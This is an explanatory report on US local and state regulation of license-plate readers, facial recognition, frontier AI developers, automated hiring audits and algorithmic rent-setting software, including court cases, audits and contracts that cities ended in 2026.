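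The first ban unintentionally covered city-issued iPhones that unlock by recognising their user's face, and the supervisors had to amend it before the end of the year.

Several governments later loosened their limits or let them expire. Virginia effectively barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it again under conditions in 2022. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, but in 2022 let police use it to investigate violent crimes.

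Some police also got around the bans by asking outside agencies to run facial recognition searches. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times since 2019, and that police in Austin, Texas, had done it 13 times. San Francisco's ordinance covered information obtained from the technology as well as its use, so better drafting would not have solved the problem.

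In New Orleans, a private non-profit called Project NOLA ran a camera network that scanned the faces of passers-by and alerted officers' phones when it found a match with a watch list. The city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. Police paused the alerts in 2025, shortly before the *Post* revealed the arrangement. Other agencies and private cameras also weaken limits on plate readers.

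### Why a council needs less power to drop a camera than to stop a data centre

A county needs zoning or similar powers to stop a data centre, because it is restricting what somebody else does with private land. It usually needs only control of its own police, budget and contracts to stop using plate readers. Hill County, Texas, could not find a law that let it pause data centres, but it could let a camera contract expire without any special law.

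A camera supplier also has no equivalent of a developer's vested right, only the rights in its contract, which may include payment for the rest of the term if a city leaves early. Many governments therefore wait for the renewal date, but Flock's standard terms renew the contract automatically unless the customer gives 30 days' notice. New Bedford, Massachusetts, gave written notice on 8 October 2026 for a contract that expired on 12 November, according to *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract* (Bianchi, 2026).

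Most sheriffs are elected, so a county board may have little say over how a sheriff uses equipment, even if it controls the sheriff's budget. If a grant or a private donor pays for the cameras, the board may have no say.

Mayors and councils can disagree too. In 2025 Denver's council unanimously refused to extend the city's Flock contract. The mayor then signed a shorter extension priced just below $500,000, the amount at which contracts need council approval.

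### How a surveillance ordinance works

A surveillance ordinance deals with that problem by requiring council approval regardless of what the technology costs. Santa Clara County, California, adopted the first in 2016, and more than 20 local governments have since passed their own, many based on a model from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

San Diego's 2022 ordinance requires a department that wants a surveillance tool to write a policy on how it will use the tool and a report on the likely effects, and to hold public meetings in the affected districts. An advisory board of residents and specialists then makes a non-binding recommendation, and the council votes in public. In 2023 the council approved the police department's plan for plate readers and camera-equipped street lamps, even though the board opposed it.

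The ordinance also requires a yearly review at which the council can withdraw its approval, and San Diego's plate-reader programme ended this way. Stephen Whitburn, a council member who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, changed his mind in October 2026. He still thought the cameras helped solve crimes and that the city's police used them responsibly, but said many residents feared their use in the federal immigration crackdown, according to KOGO's *City Council Votes To End Flock Camera Contract* (2026). His change of position made a 5–4 majority against the cameras possible.

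Two more members changed sides after learning that the police had used the cameras to track an officer and a domestic violence victim. That made the majority large enough to override a veto, and the mayor said he would not veto the measure. The council president brought the review forward from December to 16 November, and the vote that day was unanimous, NBC 7 San Diego reported. The council also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the street-lamp cameras but renewed approval for dozens of other police surveillance tools.

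San Diego's ordinance gave opponents a fixed date for the council's decision and a written record to argue from. But the council had approved the same cameras at earlier reviews, so how strictly an ordinance limits surveillance depends on the members who apply it. Voters can also weaken an ordinance, as San Franciscans did in March 2024 when they approved a measure that lets police use a new surveillance technology for a year before they need a policy approved by the supervisors.

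### The contracts that ended in 2026

The decisions below all ended, or will end, a city's use of Flock cameras, but by different routes:

| City | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wylie, Texas | Late August | The council voted against renewal |
| Fort Wayne, Indiana | 25 August | The council voted 8–0 to stop, with one member absent |
| Tempe, Arizona | 26 August | The city switched off all 33 cameras |
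| Albany, California | 8 September | The council rejected a replacement supplier days before the Flock contract expired |
| El Paso, Texas | 15 September | The council voted 8–0 to remove the cameras within 60 days |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | 22 September | The council voted to stop, with only the mayor against |
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | 8 October | The city gave notice that it would not renew |
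| San Diego, California | 16 November | The council withdrew its approval |
| Columbus, Ohio | 25 December | The contract is due to expire |

Fort Wayne's council took longer than some others to decide. Its Flock camera contract came up for renewal early in the summer, and the council spent weeks on study and public comment before rejecting it (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). *Wylie is getting 'DeFlocked'* (Jones, 2026) presents Wylie's vote as a success for local opponents when other North Texas cities faced similar protests.

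In 2026, El Paso's city council voted to remove the city's Flock cameras and prohibit new contracts, months after rejecting a proposal to drop the cameras by six votes to two. Tricarico (2026), in *El Paso City Council votes to remove Flock cameras, prohibit new contracts*, reports that the second vote came after Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and that the police department had already stopped using the state-funded ones. The city must cover any hardware still up after 60 days with opaque bags.

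Evanston, Illinois, had already needed something similar to the bags. After the city ended its contract in 2025, Flock took down its cameras and then put them back without permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras until the company removed them again.

Officials were often more concerned about outsiders' access to the data than about its use by their own officers. Plymouth council member Joel Spoonheim called the cameras potentially life-saving in the hands of the city's police but worried about outsiders with lower standards, according to Kelley. In Los Angeles, the main obstacle was ownership of the data. The police department announced in July that it would not renew its contract with Flock, but the two were still negotiating in September, according to Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. The city's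 police commission now requires public comment and a vote before any new contract.

Sherburne County is among more than a dozen Minnesota jurisdictions that have paused or ended their use of Flock cameras. Several Florida sheriffs cancelled their contracts after Governor Ron DeSantis criticised the cameras in August, and some smaller Texas counties followed Abbott's order.

National counts of governments dropping plate readers differ in what they include. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that Secure Justice had recorded 214 cities and counties leaving Flock since 2021 by the end of August. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions, and it dates each entry by the vote or announcement rather than the day the cameras were switched off. The Institute for Justice's stricter list of 284 is a better guide to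 how many governments have given up plate readers altogether. That number is equal to only about 5 per cent of the more than 6,000 communities that Flock says it serves.

### Why most places have kept their cameras

Most police chiefs still want plate readers, and most councils still pay for them. El Paso's police chief said the readers sped up investigations and were used under strict oversight. Albany's chief said they had helped in hit-and-run and burglary cases. Neither persuaded his council, but the same argument succeeds elsewhere. In December 2025, Oakland's council approved a new two-year Flock contract worth about $2.25 million, six years after the city banned facial recognition.

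Plymouth's mayor, Jeffry Wosje, made the most direct case for the cameras when he cast the only vote to keep them. He said the choice was between keeping residents safe and avoiding Flock's bad publicity, and he was willing to take some criticism. The best study of fixed cameras found a modest fall in car theft, so a council with a serious car-theft problem could reasonably agree with him.

Others have responded with reviews. Atlanta, where Flock has its headquarters, ordered a 30-day review in August 2026 after several cases of police misuse in the area. About 5,000 plate readers operate in greater Atlanta, so a city that dropped its cameras would still be surrounded by many others. Norfolk, Virginia, has defended its cameras in court, and opponents were still urging it to cancel its contract in October, according to WHRO's *Anti-Flock camera group rallies to push Norfolk to cancel contract*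 (2026).

### What states have done

Florida has come closest to a state ban on plate readers since the backlash began. On 31 August 2026 its transport department announced that it would revoke permits for the readers on state highways and issue no more. In a memo quoted by Coster (2026) in *Florida bans highway license-plate readers as backlash over surveillance spreads*, the department cited reports of misuse and a rapid increase in cameras. It could act without the legislature because it controls what others install beside its roads. Its decision doesn't cover city streets or private car parks, which it doesn't control.

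In Texas, Governor Abbott's order of 28 August stops state agencies from spending public funds on Flock cameras, but cities can still pay for cameras themselves. *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the order came just before *The Texas Tribune* revealed that a state agency had put at least $30 million into a camera network.

Legislatures have mostly regulated plate readers rather than removed them. State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State* (2026) found statutes in 28 states as of late November, though some are very narrow. Indiana's covers only homeowners' associations, and Kansas's only exempts plate data from public-records requests. The 22 states without a listed statute include Texas, New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

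State lawmakers have become much more active on license plate readers. In 2025 at least 16 states considered bills, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025). The Statehouse Reporting Project's *State lawmakers propose guardrails* reports that legislators in 35 states proposed nearly 100 bills in 2026. Washington, Oregon, Connecticut, New Mexico, Kentucky and New Jersey passed new laws. Connecticut's law, in force since October, requires police to delete records after 21 days. It also forbids them to use the data for immigration enforcement or to investigate reproductive and gender-affirming care that is legal in the state.

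Retention periods vary more than any other rule. The last column below applies each one to the earlier example of a city with 90 cameras that record 500,000 plates a day:

| State | How long police may or must keep ordinary records | Records held at any time |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | About 1,000 |
| Connecticut, Maine, Virginia | 21 days | 10.5 million |
| Arkansas | 150 days | 75 million |
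| Colorado | 3 years | About 550 million |
| Alabama | 5 years | About 900 million |

Until 2016, New Hampshire effectively kept police from using plate readers at all. Its three-minute limit on keeping plate data gives police enough time to check a plate against a hot list and alert an officer, but prevents anyone from later looking up where an ordinary driver went last week. A 21-day limit still allows most of these searches, because police usually begin an investigation within days of a crime.

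Other states rely more on rules about who may see the data and why. Virginia's 2025 law limits searches to listed purposes, such as criminal investigations and missing people, and generally allows sharing only with other Virginia agencies. Officers who deliberately misuse the system commit a misdemeanour. Since 2024, Illinois has forbidden police to share plate data for immigration enforcement or for investigations of abortions that are lawful in the state. Out-of-state agencies must promise in writing not to use the data for those purposes.

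California's 2015 law lets public agencies share license plate data only with other public agencies, and the state's attorney general reads this as excluding federal and out-of-state agencies. The Highway Patrol may keep records for 60 days. Other agencies choose their own retention periods and must publish them. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to tighten the law. Another bill failed in the legislature in 2026, the fifth attempt to fail according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

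### Do police need a warrant to search plate records?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search. Courts have traditionally not treated watching a car on a public road as a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another. Courts now disagree about whether a large, searchable archive of such sightings is different.

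Opponents of plate readers base their main argument on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant, containing 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that obtaining the records was a search, because such records reveal all of a person's movements.

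The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit extended that reasoning in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore had hired a company to photograph the city from aircraft. The planes covered about 90 per cent of it for some 12 hours a day, taking one picture a second. People appeared only as dots, but police could identify many of them by following the dots to their homes. The court ruled eight to seven that looking through these images was a search.

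Norfolk, Virginia, is in the same circuit, so the Baltimore ruling binds judges there. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued over the city's Flock camera network. WHRO (2026) reported that the cameras had photographed Schmidt's car 475 times and Arrington's 325 times in four and a half months, or about 3.5 and 2.4 times a day. That is far fewer than the 101 location points a day in Carpenter. The earlier figure of 526 for Schmidt came from the lawsuit.

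The district judge in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) ruled without a trial for the city, which the federal government had supported in a filed statement. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) explains that the judge found the city's plate readers do not capture the whole of a person's movements. The judge left open whether plate readers could ever become that intrusive, saying only that in Norfolk they were "not today". A city that keeps adding cameras could therefore lose a later case.

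The residents appealed to the Fourth Circuit, and their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) on 13 April. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December. Its decision will bind federal courts in five states, from Maryland to South Carolina.

In early October a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Kyle*. A Tulsa County deputy had searched Flock's records for a car because it had California plates. The deputy gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons but had seen no violation, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). The search returned a month of records with more than 50 sightings across several states. Hill relied on *Carpenter* and on *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the Supreme Court treated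 police access to Google's location records as a search. She excluded the evidence and called the network "indiscriminate mass surveillance".

Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, so the cameras recorded Kyle's movements less thoroughly than Schmidt's. Hill gave weight to the network's reach and the lack of any reason to suspect the driver, whereas the Norfolk judge focused on how much the cameras had captured.

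In November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning in a case about a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. He held that a plate reader gives only a snapshot of a car, and that courts must not speculate about what Flock's system might later be able to do (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Neither judge's ruling binds the other.

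Legal commentators disagree about how courts are ruling on plate readers. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent federal and state cases suggest the readers are unconstitutional. Reason, a libertarian magazine that is critical of the cameras, notes that courts have almost always sided with the police. For example, the day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a state constitutional challenge to San Jose's network. Police still win most cases, but *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* give appeal courts good grounds to rule against them.

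Even a complete victory for the challengers would probably leave the cameras in place, because it would restrict only searches of past records.

### Can a city leave Flock and still have plate readers?

Ending a contract with Flock does not necessarily end the surveillance, because cities can hire competitors such as Motorola Solutions and Axon. Tempe now says it will not hire another company, but it had not always intended to go without plate readers, according to *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026).

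The police department in Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, asked for proposals and received six. It recommended Motorola's, which offered 24 cameras instead of the existing 34 and a public dashboard showing how police used the data. Four council members voted against the contract and a fifth abstained (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). John Miki, one of the four, said that he wanted officers to have the right tools but that residents did not trust the companies or outsiders who might get access to the data, a concern that a better contract could not fully resolve.

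In El Paso and San Diego, replacement cameras from any supplier would need a new council vote. In a city without that requirement, a police chief may be able to sign a small contract or accept a grant without asking the council.

Switching suppliers can still reduce how widely the data is shared if the new contract restricts outside access, but it can also increase sharing. Motorola owns DRN, which collects licence plate records from cameras on private vehicles, including those of repossession agents, and sells access to the records. Police in a city that has removed every public camera could still pay to search a database like this, unless the council forbids it.

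These limits largely don't cover private cameras. Shopping centres and homeowners' associations can install plate readers and share the records with police. In October New York's legislature passed a bill requiring consumer-protection officials to regulate private plate readers, but it exempts police networks, according to Crow's Nest's *New York passes license plate reader bill* (2026). Such a law and a city's decision to drop its own cameras could together cover much more than either would alone. But New York has no statute on police use, so cities that keep their cameras largely set their own rules.

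Cameras run by neighbouring governments leave another gap in a city's limits. A driver who lives in a city without cameras may pass a sheriff's camera on the way to work. City police can ask the sheriff to search for that driver, just as San Francisco's police asked others for facial recognition searches. A council can forbid such requests, but it would need to check its officers' communications to know whether they complied.

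### Have police obeyed the state laws?

Audits have repeatedly found that agencies have not fully complied with the limits. In 2020, California's state auditor reviewed the police in Los Angeles and Fresno and the sheriffs of Sacramento and Marin counties. None of the four fully complied with the state's 2015 law on licence plate readers, and the investigators thought the problem was probably widespread among the hundreds of agencies using the readers, according to EFF. Los Angeles had kept more than 320 million images, 99.9 per cent of them of vehicles that were not on a hot list when photographed.

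EFF has also gone to court over California agencies that shared data with federal and out-of-state police. To settle one such case, the Marin County sheriff agreed in 2022 to stop sharing data this way. In 2025 the state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon over the same practice. San Francisco's audit found in May 2026, more than ten years after the law passed, that a regional centre had been searching the data on behalf of agencies that the law excludes.

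In August 2025 the Illinois Secretary of State announced that an audit had found US Customs and Border Protection searching Illinois plate records through Flock. He said this broke state law, and Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies. The breaches in Washington state and Minnesota came to light only after researchers or journalists obtained the search logs.

These failures occurred because the rules rely on officers and agencies to comply. Officers can evade both laws on the purpose of a search and Flock's own rules by giving a false reason, and the Tulsa deputy's two labels would have passed most automatic checks. Laws that limit sharing depend on each agency choosing the right settings and on its partners not passing the data on. A short retention period is easier to enforce, because a supplier can delete records automatically and an auditor can check whether any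 old ones remain. It also limits the damage when somebody breaks the other rules, although a police department elsewhere may copy a record before it is deleted.

Penalties are often too weak to change an agency's behaviour. Californians can sue if a violation of the plate-reader law harms them, and a court can award at least $2,500. But drivers rarely learn that an agency has shared their records, and they would have to show that the sharing harmed them. Virginia makes it a misdemeanour for an individual to deliberately misuse a plate-reader system, but this does little to stop a department from setting up its data sharing carelessly.

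Prosecutors can be much tougher on individual officers, even without a plate-reader law. Texas has no such law, but a grand jury in Lufkin indicted a police officer on 100 felony charges of misusing Flock data. States could put similar pressure on departments by suspending their access to the network after a serious breach, or by withholding grants until they pass an independent audit.

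## What other AI rules have states and cities made, and how have they fared?

States have made rules for the companies that build the largest AI models, and both states and cities have regulated software that helps choose employees or set rents. Few of these rules have much of a track record. New York's and Illinois's laws on large developers take effect in January 2027, and Colorado repealed its law on automated decisions before it applied. New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since 2023, but few employers have published the audits it requires. A city can find out about a data centre or its own camera contract much more easily than it can find out which program a private employer uses.

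### The largest AI developers

California enacted the first of three similar state laws, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" because it relies on companies disclosing what they do. Companies do not need a licence to release a model, and the law does not set a safety test that models must pass.

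SB 53 covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that total. Only a handful of models had passed the threshold by mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

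The main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents, such as losing control of a model that then injures someone.

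New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same computing and revenue thresholds and also require a published framework. They differ from SB 53 mainly in their deadlines, audits and fines:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death | 72 hours | 72 hours |
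| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois deadline comes from Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. A developer that discovered an incident on 1 March 2027 would have until about 4 March to tell New York and Illinois, but until 16 March to tell California. A company with users in all three states will probably prepare one report to meet the shortest deadline.

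New York's law was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 as a chapter amendment, the same device that could change the state's data centre bill. The amendment lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state also dropped a requirement for outside audits during the bill's passage, but that the final law makes large developers file a disclosure statement every two years and pay fees that fund the regulator.

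The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for larger companies. Bad publicity may worry them more, particularly if the state shows that a company broke its own published promises.

Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a framework, but not whether its engineers follow it. Illinois's yearly audit is the strongest attempt to check this. The auditor must be independent, though the developer chooses and pays it. The first audits are more than a year away. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins.

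The revenue threshold leaves another gap. In the text of SB 53 published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

Local governments have almost no role in regulating AI developers. SB 53 overrides rules on frontier developers that local governments have adopted since the start of 2025, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). States are also better placed to regulate developers. Crowell & Moring notes that the three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a company cannot escape them by moving its offices.

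### Colorado's law that never took effect

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 was based on the importance of the decision rather than the size of the model. It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care, education and other necessities. It would have required the companies that make or use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC.

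The Act was due to take effect in February 2026. After attempts to amend it failed in 2025, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. Industry groups criticised it heavily, and Musk's xAI challenged it in federal court. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

The new law covers software that "materially influences" an important decision about a person. It requires transparency and record-keeping and gives people certain rights, but it drops the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. For example, a landlord who uses a program to screen tenants would have had to take steps under the 2024 Act to stop it from discriminating. Under the new law, the landlord mainly has to be open about using the program, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

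As of early December 2026, neither version is in force. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). No company ever had to comply with Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so there is no evidence from the state on whether such a duty works.

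Illinois has kept a more direct rule. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in discriminatory ways in employment decisions and required them to notify people when they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023, has the longest record of any law in this section. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it each year for race and sex bias. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

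The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives their "impact ratio":

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

Under a federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

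Missing information can also hide a low ratio. Suppose 50 more people apply without stating their sex, and the tool advances five of them. The audit could leave them out and still report 0.8. If all 50 were women, the women's true selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown race or sex were taken into account.

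### Why missing audits are hard to interpret

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 employers (5 per cent) had posted audits and 13 (3 per cent) had posted notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by failing to post audits. The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same program, but only one might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders rarely see how its recruiters use the program.

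An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have completed an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because researchers can count only the employers that comply.

Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit with poor results might help someone bring one. In 13 separate audit reports that the students found, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

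Many more audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 by November 2024, but these covered only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two percentages overstates how many companies should have published an audit but did not.

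Finding the audits took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether results had changed. One report disappeared before the researchers could save a copy.

### What the state's auditors found

New York State's comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcement, relied mainly on complaints. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline to ask about automated hiring tools, staff misdirected 75 per cent of the calls.

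The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Poor checking therefore explained some of the apparent compliance, even among companies that had published audits.

Complaints were unlikely to reveal many violations, because a rejected candidate usually doesn't know that a program scored the application, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. Job applicants also cannot sue under Local Law 144, so they depend on the city to act.

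The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to train its staff and, where appropriate, to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could show how much a recruiter relies on a score, which the published summary doesn't show.

### How cities ban rent-setting software

Landlords use software from companies such as RealPage and Yardi to decide what rent to charge. The dispute is mainly about programs that use confidential information from competing landlords. Suppose two neighbouring buildings both charge $2,000 a month. If one raises its rent to $2,100, some tenants may move to the other. But if both follow a program that uses their private lease data and recommends $2,100, tenants have no cheaper option nearby, and the landlords can end up charging more without speaking to each other.

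A 2022 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica brought this practice to wide attention. A White House report in late 2024 estimated that such pricing cost American renters nearly $4 billion in 2023, according to Common Dreams.

By August 2026, 13 cities and one county had adopted restrictions, according to the list in Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). San Francisco's took effect first. Most allow landlords to use pricing software in general but forbid programs that use competitors' private data or coordinate rents. The penalties vary widely:

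| Place | In effect since | What a landlord may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 | Up to $1,000 per violation, which can mean per home per month |
| Philadelphia | February 2025 | $2,000 per violation or three times the tenant's loss |
| Providence, Rhode Island | May 2025 | Up to $500 per violation per day |
| Seattle | July 2025 | Up to $7,500 per violation |
| Minneapolis | March 2026 | Whatever a court awards to a tenant who sues |

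Counting each home and month separately makes penalties grow quickly. A San Francisco landlord that used banned software for a year in a building with 200 flats could face:

200 flats × 12 months × $1,000 = $2.4 million

That is more than four times the yearly maximum for a single violation of New York City's hiring law. San Francisco tenants can also sue, which gives lawyers a reason to look for violations.

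### The lawsuits and what they have changed

In July and August 2026, tenants filed at least six lawsuits under the bans in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia. Providence also sued Audubon Capital Partners, accusing it of using a banned pricing system at a building called 95 Lofts. These cases are at an early stage.

Morgan Lewis, which advises property companies, notes that the tenants' new lawsuits draw heavily on evidence from earlier antitrust cases, including public admissions about which landlords used which products. The US Justice Department, several states and groups of renters had already spent years investigating RealPage and its customers under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices together.

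Those antitrust cases also produced the largest settlements. Greystar, the country's biggest landlord, agreed to pay $50 million to renters and $7 million to nine states, Fortune (2025) reported. The states' settlement comes to about $7 for each of the nearly 950,000 rental homes Greystar manages. A federal judge has preliminarily approved a nationwide fund of $359.9 million from several property managers, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota renters*. The companies denied wrongdoing, and none of this money comes from the city bans.

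In November 2025 RealPage agreed with the Justice Department to restrict its use of competitors' confidential data. Other software companies have also changed their products. The antitrust cases encouraged these changes and the bans may have too, but their effects are hard to separate. If landlords everywhere now use modified software, comparing rents in Minneapolis with rents in a city without a ban would reveal little about the effect of the Minneapolis ban.

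The changes also give landlords a defence. They can admit subscribing to RealPage but argue that they had switched off the prohibited feature before the city's ban took effect. Tenants then have to prove which version each building used in each month.

Some landlords may argue that cities lack the legal authority to impose these bans, as developers have argued about data centre moratoriums. RealPage sued Berkeley, California, over its ban but dropped the case in January 2026 and cannot bring the same claims again. It has also challenged a broader New York State law, arguing that a ban on recommending rents violates its right to free speech. According to Patterson Belknap, the two sides were due to file their main arguments in February 2026.

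### Finding software that nobody has to declare

A developer usually has to apply for a permit before building a data centre, and neighbours can see the construction. Hill County, Texas, required no permit, so it learned of planned data centres mostly by word of mouth. Private employers in New York City also need no permit to use hiring software, and their neighbours can't see them using it.

A city should find it easier to track the software it uses itself, because it can search its own contracts, but it still needs an official responsible for collecting the information. New York has struggled with this task too. In 2023 the state comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI in city agencies. City & State New York's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a follow-up audit in August 2026 found the city had only partly carried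 out the recommendations.

Cities could make private software easier to find. New York, for example, could require employers to file their audits in a public register, and to file a short statement if they use a hiring program but consider it exempt. Officials could then check the exemptions, which are now almost invisible. Software suppliers would also be a useful source of information because they know who their customers are. But Wright and colleagues point out that the city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than software companies based elsewhere. States have less of this difficulty because they have wider powers and more resources for investigations.

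New York's council has since banned personalised pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set each customer's price. The ban will be hard to enforce for a similar reason, because shoppers normally see only one price and would have to compare it with someone else's to spot a difference. The department that enforces the city's hiring law now has a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their pricing models, hiring tools and customer-service chatbots before the department contacts them.

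## Can Washington or a state legislature override local rules, and has Washington left a gap?

Congress could override many state and local rules on AI and data centres, but it had not done so by early December 2026, and the president cannot do it alone. State legislatures can override their counties and cities more easily, although public opinion makes that unlikely for data centres. Washington has left a clear gap in privacy law and a partial one in AI safety. Zoning is not a federal gap, because local governments were responsible for it long before data centres existed.

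### What federal law leaves out

The United States has no general privacy law. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of records, such as medical files and credit reports. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 limits what state licensing offices may disclose about drivers, but police cameras read plates directly from cars. No federal statute deals specifically with police use of plate readers.

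There is no federal approval process for building a private data centre on private land either. Federal regulators do approve the routes of interstate gas pipelines, and the pipeline company can then force landowners to sell it the land it needs.

The federal proposal with the widest support concerns electricity bills. On 16 September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). It would amend a 1978 energy law to make state utility regulators consider a federal standard under which data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, though regulators could reject the standard. The House energy committee had approved the bill on 21 July, according to Davidson's *House committee approves data center energy bill* (2026). The committee narrowed it to facilities that use power mainly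 for computing, after which steelmakers dropped their objections.

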